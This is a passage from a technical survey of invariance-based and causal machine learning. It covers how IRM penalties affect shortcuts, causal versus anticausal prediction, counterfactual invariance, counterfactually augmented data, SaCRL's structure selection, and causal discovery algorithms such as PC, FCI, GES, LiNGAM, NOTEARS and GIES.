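Increasing the quadratic penalty $\lambda_2$ lowers the numerator, which reaches zero at a finite value of $\lambda_2$. Increasing the quartic penalty $\lambda_4$ only raises the denominator, so the influence shrinks but never reaches zero.

For instance, let $\mu = 0.1$ and $m = 1$. Suppose a shortcut has $a = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, and a more stable feature has $a = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

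| Penalty | Influence of shortcut | Influence of stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic, $\lambda_2 = 10$ | 0 | 0.37 |
| Quartic, $\lambda_4 = 10$ | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The quadratic penalty eliminates the shortcut at $\lambda_2 = 6.3$ and the stable feature at $\lambda_2 = 48$. Between those values, the model keeps only the stable feature. If the stable feature were weak and the shortcut strong, the order could reverse, and then no setting of $\lambda_2$ would remove the shortcut without also removing the stable feature.

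The theory classifies existing methods by the leading terms of their penalties. This term is quadratic for methods that match average features across environments, and for a method proposed by Koyama and Yamaguchi that aligns gradients across environments. It is quartic for methods that match only the covariances. Experiments with small networks, including one on MNIST images, agreed with the predicted behaviour. In the running example, IRMv1 likewise shrinks the weight on the laboratory reading without removing it.

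However, the formula requires $\gamma$ to be known. Wang, He and Cui acknowledge that a finite set of training environments does not determine a feature's true sensitivity without further causal assumptions. The theory can therefore predict how a penalty will affect a feature of given sensitivity, but not whether the sensitivity measured in training is the one that matters after deployment.

### The invariance principle after IRM

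Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited", and attributes this partly to the difficulty of the two-level problem and partly to the data. A class label supplies only a few bits of information per example, which is too little to tell which mechanism a network has learned.

Lopez-Paz still defends the underlying principle. Language models learn to produce probable text, and a falsehood becomes probable if it appears often enough in the training data. If one large source repeatedly stated that Berlin is the capital of France, a model would learn to produce that claim. A person would check the claim against newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers, and would dismiss it if only one of them supported it. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, Lopez-Paz argues that a fact is objective if it stays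 the same under every admissible change of perspective.

Lopez-Paz proposes applying this when a model answers a question. The model first lists perspectives that might affect the answer, such as those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist considering the same symptoms. It answers from each perspective, then extracts what the answers share, or abstains if they share nothing. Developers could also train the model on the result. Unlike self-consistency, an existing technique that takes a majority vote among many answers to the same prompt, this procedure varies the prompt. He expects written reasoning to help where class labels did not, because it can reveal that a model identified a waterbird from the water behind it. This works only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

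The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and like IRM it depends on the choice of environments. Perspectives generated by one model share its training data, so an error present throughout that data would remain in every perspective. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to supply more independent environments. He also considers the objection that a large enough data set would contain every correlation in every environment, making an explicit search for invariance unnecessary. He replies that new environments keep arising, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training data.

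## Choosing the invariance from the direction of cause and effect

Invariant causal prediction and IRM both look for features that predict $Y$ in the same way in every environment. This makes sense when the features cause $Y$. In many tasks the features are effects of $Y$, and then a reliable feature can fail this test.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call prediction causal if it runs from cause to effect and anticausal if it runs from effect to cause. Predicting an illness from an exposure is causal. Predicting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina, from a photograph of the eye is anticausal, because the disease causes the damage shown in the photograph. Recognizing a handwritten digit is also anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7, for example, produces the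 image.

In both cases, the mechanism is the distribution of the effect given the cause, and it should not depend on how common each cause is. In causal prediction the mechanism is $P(y \mid x)$, which is exactly what the model has to learn. In anticausal prediction it is $P(x \mid y)$, and the model needs

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')},$$

which changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common.

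Suppose a screening program flags 90% of patients who have retinopathy and 10% of those who don't. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the flagged patients have it. In a clinic where 50% have the disease, 90% of the flagged patients have it. The program has the same error rates in both clinics, but a test that compares the disease rate among flagged patients between clinics would reject the flag as unstable.

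The remedy here is to keep the feature and update the prevalence. If the new clinic has no diagnoses yet, the share of flagged patients is enough to estimate the prevalence, just as average laboratory readings were enough for Goddard and Xiang to estimate risks.

Schölkopf and colleagues also derive a prediction about semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of $P(x)$. In a causal task, $P(x)$ should contain no information about the mechanism $P(y \mid x)$, so the extra data should not help. In an anticausal task, $P(x)$ is a mixture of the class distributions, and clusters in the unlabelled data can show the boundaries between classes.

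They checked this against published results. In one collection of regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets that they classified as anticausal or confounded ($p = 0.016$, the lowest possible value for a two-sided test on seven data sets). On the nine classified as causal, unlabelled data usually helped little ($p = 0.65$). The classifications were their own judgements, and nine data sets are too few to establish that unlabelled data never help in causal problems. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that later work found similar results in language tasks.

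### Predictions that ignore an attribute

A retinal photograph also depends on the lighting in the room, which should not affect the diagnosis. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of requirement into a definition. Let $Z$ be the irrelevant attribute, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

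$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

One of their examples is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the task is anticausal. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the apparent genre but should not change the predicted rating. Another example is predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the task is causal, and the irrelevant attribute is whether the review is positive or negative.

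Counterfactual invariance cannot be checked directly, because each review is observed in only one version and the equations needed to compute the other are unknown. But the causal graph implies conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. Let $X^\perp$ be the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor can depend only on $X^\perp$, so any independence between $X^\perp$ and $Z$ must also hold between its predictions and $Z$. D-separation then gives the conditions in the table, where $U$ is a hidden common cause and $S$ is selection into the sample.

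| How $Y$ and $Z$ came to be associated | Path from $X^\perp$ to $Z$ | Implied condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal task, common cause | $X^\perp \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \to Z$ | $f(X)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |
| Causal task, common cause | $X^\perp \to Y \leftarrow U \to Z$ | $f(X)$ independent of $Z$ |
| Causal task, selection | $X^\perp \to Y \to S \leftarrow Z$ | $f(X)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |

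In the anticausal task, the path runs through $Y$, so conditioning on $Y$ blocks it. In the causal task with a common cause, $Y$ is a collider, so the path is already blocked and conditioning on $Y$ would open it. With selection, the data are conditioned on the collider $S$, which opens a path that conditioning on $Y$ blocks. This case also requires that the rest of the text gives no further information about $Y$ once $X^\perp$ and $Z$ are known.

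These conditions correspond to familiar definitions of fairness if $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex. Independence from $Z$ is demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions for each group. Independence given $Y$ is equalised odds, which requires the same distribution across groups only among people with the same outcome. Veitch and colleagues point out that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies one or the other depending on the causal structure.

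### Why the conditions are not enough

A predictor can satisfy the right condition and still depend on $Z$. Suppose a review contains a feature $A$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, unaffected by $Z$ and unrelated to $Y$. Let the predictor output 1 when $A$ and $Z$ differ and 0 when they agree. Half of its outputs are 1 whatever $Z$ is, so it satisfies both independence conditions, yet changing $Z$ reverses every prediction. This can happen because the conditions only compare groups of reviews, while counterfactual invariance requires the prediction for each review to stay the same when $Z$ changes. Omitted common causes of $Z$ and $X$, or values of $Z$ missing from the training data, can also hide an effect of $Z$ on the predictions.

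Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model worse. Suppose 70% of the comedies in a training set have good ratings, compared with 30% of the horror films. A model that identifies every reviewer's opinion correctly will predict a good rating for 70% of comedies and 30% of horror films. This satisfies the anticausal condition, since the prediction is the same for all films with the same rating. It violates the other condition, which requires equal rates for the two genres. Penalizing the violation pushes the model to predict fewer good ratings for comedies and more for horror films, so it has to use genre.

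Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment they marked the words "the" and "a" with extra letters that correlated with the review's score, then switched the marks at test time. The conditional penalty, which matches this anticausal task, cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The unconditional penalty reached 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it reduced accuracy.

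In another experiment, models predicted whether a product had a "clothing" tag, and the attribute was the sentiment of the review. Training with the unconditional penalty made the predictions change more when positive and negative adjectives were swapped than training without a penalty did. When models predicted helpfulness votes instead, the unconditional penalty was the right one and gave the best accuracy as the link between sentiment and votes shifted. The unpenalised model did worse than chance once that link reversed strongly enough.

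Counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Detail then helps predict helpfulness in every environment, but an invariant predictor must ignore whatever part of it comes from enthusiasm. Veitch and colleagues show that such a predictor therefore does not always have the best worst-case performance. Their guarantee for new environments compares only invariant predictors. If the causal relations and the overall distribution of $Y$ stay the same, the one with the lowest training error is also the best of them in the new environment. For causal tasks with a common cause, this requires the effects of $X^\perp$ and $U$ on $Y$ to add up without interacting.

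### Sorting methods by structure

Veitch and colleagues assume that the analyst can name and measure the attribute, but often the analyst knows only which clinic a photograph came from. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) treat the irrelevant factors as hidden and use the environment $E$ instead. They assume that environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of $Y$ and those factors. For example, staff may be more likely to leave the lights on for patients with poor eyesight, and this habit may vary between clinics.

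Under this assumption, they prove that only three families of causal graph are possible. Each family implies a different condition on a learned representation $\phi(X)$ that ignores the irrelevant factors.

| Structure | Example | Implied condition | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Retinopathy from a photograph | $\phi(X)$ independent of $E$ given $Y$ | Match feature distributions within each class |
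| Confounded outcome | Helpfulness from a review | $\phi(X)$ independent of $E$ | Match overall feature distributions |
| Confounded descendant | Disease from a mix of its causes and effects | $Y$ independent of $E$ given $\phi(X)$ | Invariant causal prediction; IRM in a weaker form |

Researchers had proposed all of these methods for learning "invariant" features, although the methods generally contradict one another. Wang and Veitch use the table to explain some conflicting results. In one comparison they cite, which used only anticausal tasks, matching features within each class consistently beat matching them overall.

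The right invariance condition guarantees stable predictions only for confounded descendants, where the invariant features are the parents of $Y$. In anticausal tasks, the error can still grow as the class balance changes. For confounded outcomes there is no general guarantee, because the hidden cause acts on $Y$ directly and may change the relation between $Y$ and the features in any way.

IRM needs a correction in anticausal tasks. In the screening example, the disease rate among flagged patients is 50% in one clinic and 90% in the other, so no single prediction is optimal in both. Wang and Veitch weight each example by $P_0(y)/P_e(y)$, where $P_0$ is a fixed reference distribution. If the reference prevalence is 50%, the weighted disease rate among flagged patients is 90% in both clinics, and IRM can use the flag.

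They tested the correction on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Shape matched the label 75% of the time, while colour matched it 80–95% of the time in training but 10% in testing. They also varied the share of negative labels between 10% and 90% across the four training environments. IRMv1 then learned to predict the positive label only when shape and colour both indicated it. Its outputs imply a test accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 75% for the weighted version, which ignored colour.

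When Wang and Veitch instead produced the imbalance by varying the shape bit and letting shape cause the label, the results reversed. Ordinary IRMv1 used shape alone, while the weighted version always output zero because reweighting had made the relation between shape and label differ between environments. Wang and Veitch warn that balancing classes, which is often a routine step, changes which causal structure the method assumes.

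### Editing the data instead

Data augmentation can avoid the choice of structure. If a developer can transform each input to show every possible value of the irrelevant factors without changing anything else, then requiring the same representation for all versions gives a counterfactually invariant predictor under any of the three structures. Varying the brightness of a retinal photograph covers one such factor. But transformations rarely cover every irrelevant factor, and some alter relevant ones, as when changing a bird's colour changes which species the image may show.

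Counterfactually augmented data work the other way around. People edit a text just enough to change its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. An editor who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place. The word then appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts either.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain why this might help. A hidden factor $H$ influences a causal feature and a spurious one:

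$$X_1 := H + N_1, \qquad X_2 := H + N_2, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y.$$

With perfect measurements, regression gives $X_2$ no weight. Suppose instead that the model sees $X_1$ with measurement noise of variance $s$. If $H$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variance 1, their formula gives the weights

$$b_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}.$$

At $s = 1$ these are 0.6 and 0.2, so the model relies partly on the spurious feature because it observes the causal one with noise. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like this measurement noise. Editing resembles an intervention on $X_1$, which cuts its link to $X_2$ and returns the spurious weight to zero. They also give an anticausal version, in which the editor changes the label and writes the text that would have followed. The conclusion is the same, so the editor doesn't need to know whether the text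 causes the label or the label causes the text.

The model also predicts that adding noise to the causal words should make a classifier rely more on spurious ones and do worse on new kinds of text, while noise in the other words should have a relatively mild effect there, or even help. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues inserted random words in place of either the words that editors had changed or those they had left alone, trained classifiers on the result, and measured the change in accuracy. They used IMDb film reviews for training and Yelp reviews as the new kind of text.

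| Classifier | Words replaced | Change on IMDb | Change on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | Edited | −11 points | −28.7 points |
| Linear (SVM) | Unedited | −10 points | +1.5 points |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

The two kinds of noise reduced accuracy by similar amounts on IMDb, but on Yelp, noise in the edited words reduced it far more. This supports the idea that editors had found words whose meaning carries over from one dataset to the other, although removing the other words improved accuracy only for the linear classifier. The pattern did not appear when Kaushik and colleagues instead chose the words by a network's attention weights or gradients.

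Adding human-edited reviews to the training data also worked better than adding more unedited ones. BERT trained on 1,700 reviews and their edited versions scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews and 86.6% on Yelp, compared with 80.0% and 84.3% when trained on the same total number of unedited reviews. Training on reviews rewritten by automatic style-transfer programs gave lower scores than training on human edits in every comparison.

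### Selecting the structure from data

Human editing is expensive, and an analyst who uses a penalty may not know the causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the structure along with the representation. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far a representation violates each of Wang and Veitch's three conditions, using a kernel statistic that is zero when two variables are independent. It then minimises

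$$\text{prediction loss} - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\log\left(e^{-\beta V_1} + e^{-\beta V_2} + e^{-\beta V_3}\right),$$

where $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are the violations. For large $\beta$, the second term is close to $\lambda$ times the smallest violation. Training starts with a small $\beta$, so all three conditions have some influence, and raises it gradually. The structure with the smallest violation at the end is the one selected.

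The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. SaCRL therefore needs environments that differ enough to distinguish the conditions. In simulations of the three structures with 5,000 samples, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time. On five tasks built from published causal networks, it chose correctly in 75–95% of runs, though none of these tasks was anticausal.

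Behnam and Wang then tested SaCRL on a version of Colored MNIST. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training set, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. They regard the task as anticausal and report that SaCRL selected the anticausal structure in 92% of runs.

| Method | Condition enforced | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 27.2% |
| IRM | $Y$ independent of $E$ given $\phi(X)$, in a weaker form | 21.3% |
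| V-REx | Equal errors | 24.3% |
| CIRCE | $\phi(X)$ independent of $E$ given $Y$ | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | Selected from data | 45.2% |

SaCRL scored 18 points higher than ordinary training, but the task has two classes, so always guessing the same one would score about 50%. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test environment, which would not be available in practice. They trained on two environments, although two were too few for reliable selection in their simulations. They say they average their results over five runs, but 92% cannot be a share of five runs, so it is unclear how many runs that figure is based on.

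They attribute IRM's low score to its enforcing the condition for the wrong structure, but the way the data were constructed does not support this. In Colored MNIST, as Arjovsky and colleagues built it, shape causes the label, apart from random flips, and the label causes the colour. Only the link between label and colour varies between environments, so shape and label have the same joint distribution in all of them. Shape therefore satisfies all three conditions, including IRM's, even if the data set is called anticausal, as Ahuja and colleagues call it. Wang and Veitch make the same point about the two-bit version, where IRM fails only once the class balance varies.

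Behnam and Wang describe no change in class balance. They also do not mention flipping labels, but the argument holds without flips, because shape would then determine the label exactly in every environment and trivially satisfy IRM's condition. However, ERM's 27.2% would be very strange in that case, since shape would predict the label better than colour even in training. Either the labels were noisy or the networks had not trained long enough to learn the shapes.

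CIRCE's result also counts against their explanation. CIRCE enforces the condition they consider correct but scored 10.3%, about what a classifier would get from colour alone. They attribute this to a fixed penalty that could not overcome the colour shortcut within the shared training budget. The same problem could explain IRM's score, which was far higher in the original experiment.

If shape satisfies every condition, SaCRL cannot use it to choose between structures, so the 92% must come from something else, such as leftover colour in the representation or differences between the three statistics. With balanced labels, half of the images are red in every environment, so colour alone is independent of $E$. A network that used only colour would therefore also satisfy the confounded-outcome condition, and a penalty based on the smallest violation would do little to discourage it.

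On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, the selected structure depended on which style Behnam and Wang held out. It was anticausal when they held out paintings or sketches, and confounded descendant when they held out photographs or cartoons. Their test rejected an exact fit in all four cases, so they describe the selected structure as the closest of the three rather than the true one.

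## Inferring the causal graph from data

Invariant causal prediction looks for the parents of a single target, and SaCRL chooses among three broad structures. Causal discovery aims to recover the whole causal graph, or as much of it as the data can determine, which may be very little when the data come from a single environment.

### Why several graphs fit the same data

In the running example, an exposure causes an illness, which affects a laboratory reading, so the graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. By d-separation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are dependent but become independent given $Y$. The reversed chain $X_1 \leftarrow Y \leftarrow X_2$ and the fork $X_1 \leftarrow Y \to X_2$ imply the same. Only the collider $X_1 \to Y \leftarrow X_2$ differs, because it makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent until we condition on $Y$.

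With Gaussian noise, the match is exact. At $s = 10$, the fork

$$Y := N'_Y, \qquad X_1 := 0.5\,Y + N'_1, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2,$$

with noise variances of 20, 5 and 1, has the same joint distribution as the original model, so no sample of any size can separate them. But they disagree about actions. Under the fork, curing the illness would change the exposure. Under the reversed chain, typing 100 into every patient's record would raise the average severity to about 95, while in the original model it stays at 0.

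Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same connections, ignoring direction) and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them (Verma and Pearl, 1990, cited in Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011, *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*).

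To infer a graph from independences in the data, most methods assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation implies. This assumption rules out effects that cancel each other out.

### Independence tests: PC and FCI

The PC algorithm takes a sample of all the variables and a test of conditional independence. It assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, two variables have an arrow between them exactly when they are dependent given every set of other variables. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes the steps. The table applies them to the running example at $s = 10$, with unlimited data.

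| Step | Correlations found | Remaining connections |
|---|---|---|
| Connect every pair | – | $X_1 - Y$, $Y - X_2$, $X_1 - X_2$ |
| Test each pair | $X_1, Y$: 0.71; $Y, X_2$: 0.98; $X_1, X_2$: 0.69 | unchanged |
| Test each pair given the third variable | $X_1, Y$: 0.21; $Y, X_2$: 0.95; $X_1, X_2$: 0 | $X_1 - Y$, $Y - X_2$ |
| Look for v-structures | – | unchanged |

In the last step, PC looks at triples in which the middle variable is connected to both ends but the ends are not connected to each other, here $X_1 - Y - X_2$. The middle variable must be a collider if PC separated the ends without conditioning on it. Here PC conditioned on $Y$, so $Y$ is not a collider, and both connections stay undirected. The output represents the three graphs that fit these results.

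A little more information can settle the remaining directions. If we know the exposure came before the illness, then $X_1 \to Y$. The other edge must then be $Y \to X_2$, because $Y \leftarrow X_2$ would create a v-structure that PC has already ruled out. Data on a second cause of the illness would also be enough, such as a gene $G$ that raises severity and is unrelated to the exposure. PC separates $G$ from $X_1$ without conditioning on $Y$, so it draws $X_1 \to Y \leftarrow G$, and $Y \to X_2$ follows as before. Glymour and colleagues work through a four-variable graph of this shape, which PC recovers completely.

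The PC algorithm starts with small conditioning sets and draws them only from variables still connected to the pair being tested, which reduces the number of tests. Glymour and colleagues report that PC is feasible with tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the relations are linear or categorical.

But the tests can be wrong. Conditional on the reading, the exposure and the illness have a correlation of only 0.21. With 50 patients, a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about two times in three, and PC would then delete a real connection.

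PC can also fail when causal effects cancel. Suppose the exposure also lowers the reading directly, so that $X_2 := Y - X_1 + N_2$. This direct effect cancels the exposure's effect through $Y$, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. PC then removes the edge between them without conditioning on $Y$ and wrongly concludes that $X_1 \to Y \leftarrow X_2$, in which the laboratory reading causes the illness.

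Some authors regard faithfulness as a mild assumption because exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but Glymour and colleagues call it a strong one. In a finite sample, effects that nearly cancel look the same as effects that cancel exactly. The guarantee for PC holds only in the limit of infinite data, and PC generally provides neither error probabilities nor confidence intervals for the estimated graph.

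When variables may share hidden causes, we need another algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference). Suppose pollen causes asthma, a gene causes diabetes, and unrecorded poverty raises the risk of both diseases. Removing connections as in PC leaves pollen – asthma – diabetes – gene. Pollen and diabetes are independent without conditioning on asthma, so asthma is a collider and does not cause diabetes. By the same reasoning, diabetes does not cause asthma. The two diseases are dependent whichever recorded variables we condition on, so they must share a hidden cause, and FCI connects them with a two-headed arrow.

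FCI's output is less definite about pollen and asthma. Pollen might cause asthma, the two might share a hidden cause, or both. Glymour and colleagues point out that no method based only on conditional independence can tell these cases apart. FCI also leaves every causal relation in the running example undetermined, because even if poverty fully explained the link between exposure and illness, the exposure and the reading would still be independent given the illness.

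### Searching for the best-scoring graph

Score-based methods rate each graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood minus $\tfrac12 \log n$ for each parameter, where $n$ is the sample size. Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, but ten allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$, so scoring every graph soon becomes impossible.

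Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no arrows and moves between equivalence classes. It repeatedly adds the arrow that most improves the score until no addition improves it, then removes arrows in the same way. In the running example, connecting $Y$ and $X_2$ raises the log-likelihood by 1.52 per patient, compared with 0.35 for $X_1$ and $Y$ and 0.32 for $X_1$ and $X_2$. GES therefore connects $Y$ and $X_2$ first, and then $X_1$ and $Y$. A third connection would raise the total log-likelihood only by chance, typically by about 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 3.5 for 1,000 patients, so GES does not add it. The search ends with the same undirected chain as PC, since all three graphs in the class have the same score.

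The review *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists three assumptions for GES: no cycles, faithfulness and no hidden causes. Under some further conditions, GES finds the correct Markov equivalence class given enough data, even though each step considers only graphs that differ by one arrow. PC and GES therefore converge to the same class as the sample grows, although they can give different results on finite samples.

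### Asymmetries in the noise

Restricting the form of the mechanisms can make it possible to identify causal directions that independence tests cannot determine. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) assumes that the mechanisms are linear and that the noise terms are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian.

For example, let the exposure $X_1$ and the noise $N_Y$ be independent, each $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let $Y := X_1 + N_Y$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ leaves the residual $N_Y$, which is independent of $X_1$. Regressing $X_1$ on $Y$ gives a slope of 0.5 and the residual $X_1 - 0.5\,Y$, which is 0 when $Y$ is $-2$ or $2$ but $-1$ or $1$ when $Y$ is 0. Regression guarantees that this residual is uncorrelated with $Y$, but its size depends on $Y$, so only the causal direction leaves an independent residual. With Gaussian variables, uncorrelated residuals are automatically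 independent, so the residual is independent in both directions.

With many variables, LiNGAM can use independent component analysis, which looks for linear combinations of the data that are independent of one another. In the running example with non-Gaussian noise, these combinations are $X_1$, $Y - X_1$ and $X_2 - Y$, in an unknown order and scale. Only one way of matching them to the variables gives an acyclic graph, and it determines every arrow and coefficient. LiNGAM does not need faithfulness, so it would also work when the exposure's two effects on the reading cancel.

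Glymour and colleagues argue that non-Gaussian noise should be common in linear systems. By a theorem of Cramér, a sum of independent terms is exactly Gaussian only if every term is. But sums of many terms come close to Gaussian, and the closer they come, the harder the causal direction is to detect. Glymour and colleagues leave open whether noise in practice is usually non-Gaussian enough to detect the direction.

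Additive noise models use curvature instead. They assume $Y := f(X) + N$, where $f$ is nonlinear and the noise $N$ is independent of $X$ and may be Gaussian. Suppose severity rises steeply with exposure at first and then levels off, and the noise has the same spread at every exposure. If we model exposure as a function of severity, a moderate severity indicates the exposure fairly precisely, while a high severity is compatible with a wide range of exposures. The noise in this backward model therefore depends on severity, which violates the independence assumption. Analysts usually fit both directions and keep the one whose noise is independent of the supposed cause. They can also run PC first and use this test only for the connections that PC leaves undirected.

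The post-nonlinear model, $Y := f_2(f_1(X) + N)$, adds an invertible distortion $f_2$, such as that of a measuring instrument. Under some regularity conditions, the causal direction is identifiable except in five special cases, including the linear Gaussian model.

Inferring causal direction from a single data set requires some restriction on the function. For any two continuous variables, let $U$ be a patient's percentile for $Y$ among patients with the same $X$. $U$ is independent of $X$, and $X$ and $U$ together determine $Y$, so $Y := f(X, U)$ is a valid causal model. The same construction works with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, so without a restriction the data fit both directions. The inferred direction is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about the function's form, and Glymour and colleagues warn that the results may mislead if that form is too narrow.

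### Acyclicity as a smooth constraint

GES changes one arrow at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with numerical optimisation over all the arrows at once. Their method, NOTEARS, represents a linear model of $d$ variables by a matrix $W$, whose entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$. It minimises the squared error of predicting each variable from its parents, plus a penalty on the size of the weights, subject to

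$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0.$$

Here $W \circ W$ squares each weight, which prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix exponential is $e^A = I + A + A^2/2! + A^3/3! + \dots$. With $A = W \circ W$, each diagonal entry of $A^k$ sums the products of squared weights along every route of $k$ arrows that returns to its starting point. An acyclic graph has no such routes, so only the identity matrix $I$ contributes to the trace, and $h(W) = d - d = 0$. Any cycle makes $h$ positive.

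With two variables, a single arrow of weight 1 gives $A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. Then $A^2 = 0$, so the trace is 2 and $h = 0$. If there are arrows in both directions with weight 1, $A^2$ is the identity matrix, and

$$h = 2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2!} + \tfrac{1}{4!} + \dots\right) - 2 \approx 1.09.$$

For general weights $a$ and $b$, $h$ becomes $2\cosh(ab) - 2$. If one weight is 1, reducing the other to 0.1 lowers $h$ to about 0.01, so an optimiser can remove a cycle gradually.

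NOTEARS solves a series of unconstrained optimization problems, usually fewer than ten, increasing the penalty on $h$, its measure of cyclicity, as it goes. It stops when $h$ is nearly zero and then deletes arrows with small weights. Computing $h$ for $d$ variables takes time proportional to $d^3$.

This reformulation replaces the difficulties of combinatorial optimisation with those of non-convex optimisation, as *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) notes, so the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best. The constraint also complicates the usual test for a constrained minimum, which balances the slope of the error against the slope of the constraint, because the constraint's slope is zero at any acyclic graph. In the two-variable case, for example, the derivatives of $h$ are $2b\sinh(ab)$ and $2a\sinh(ab)$, and both are zero whenever either weight is zero. *DAGs with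 No Fears* (2020) studies a wider class of such constraints and finds that the standard conditions for applying this test do not hold.

In simulations with 10 to 100 variables, Zheng and colleagues compared NOTEARS with a fast version of GES. GES was competitive on sparse graphs, but NOTEARS made far fewer errors on denser ones. NOTEARS also found solutions close to the optimum on ten-variable graphs, which are small enough to solve exactly. The two methods tied on a set of real protein measurements.

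Even a good optimum of the squared error may be the wrong graph, because the total squared error depends on the units of measurement. In the running example with $s = 10$, ignoring the penalty on the weights, the true chain leaves errors of 10, 10 and 1 for the three variables, 21 in total, while the fork from $Y$ leaves 26. Recording the exposure in units half as large doubles every value. This raises the true chain's total to 51 but the fork's only to 41, so the method scores a graph in which the illness causes the exposure as better than the true one. NOTEARS avoids such mistakes by assuming that all the noise terms have equal variance, but an arbitrary choice of units can break that assumption.

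### What interventions add

An intervention that sets a variable independently of its causes removes the arrows into that variable. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that two graphs remain indistinguishable under a set of such interventions exactly when they are Markov equivalent and still have the same skeleton after each intervention. The theorem requires that each variable go without intervention in at least one of the data sets. The table shows which connections remain in the three candidate graphs.

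| Intervention on | $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ | $X_1 \leftarrow Y \to X_2$ | $X_1 \leftarrow Y \leftarrow X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | both | $Y - X_2$ | $Y - X_2$ |
| $Y$ | $Y - X_2$ | both | $X_1 - Y$ |
| $X_2$ | $X_1 - Y$ | $X_1 - Y$ | both |

If the first graph is correct, intervening on either the exposure or the illness identifies it. Intervening on the reading rules out only the reversed chain.

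Hauser and Bühlmann extended GES to data with known intervention targets. Their algorithm, greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES), leaves a variable out of the score wherever an experiment has set it. It also adds a phase that reverses arrows, and it returns an interventional equivalence class. In their simulated graphs of 10 to 40 variables, intervening separately on 80% of the variables identified most graphs completely. When each experiment set four variables, the error of ordinary GES, which ignores the interventions, grew with the sample size.

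Wang, Solus and colleagues (2017) proved in *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* that GIES does not, in general, find the right class given enough data, although Hauser and Bühlmann had taken their simulations as a strong hint that it does. Wang and colleagues give a seven-variable graph with two interventions on which GIES can reach a wrong graph and, with a probability of one half, get stuck there however much observational data it has. Their alternative, IGSP, searches over orderings of the variables. For each ordering, it uses independence tests to build a graph in which every arrow points forward, and swaps neighbouring variables to find a graph with fewer arrows. They prove that IGSP converges to the right class under faithfulness, and it does not require Gaussian data.

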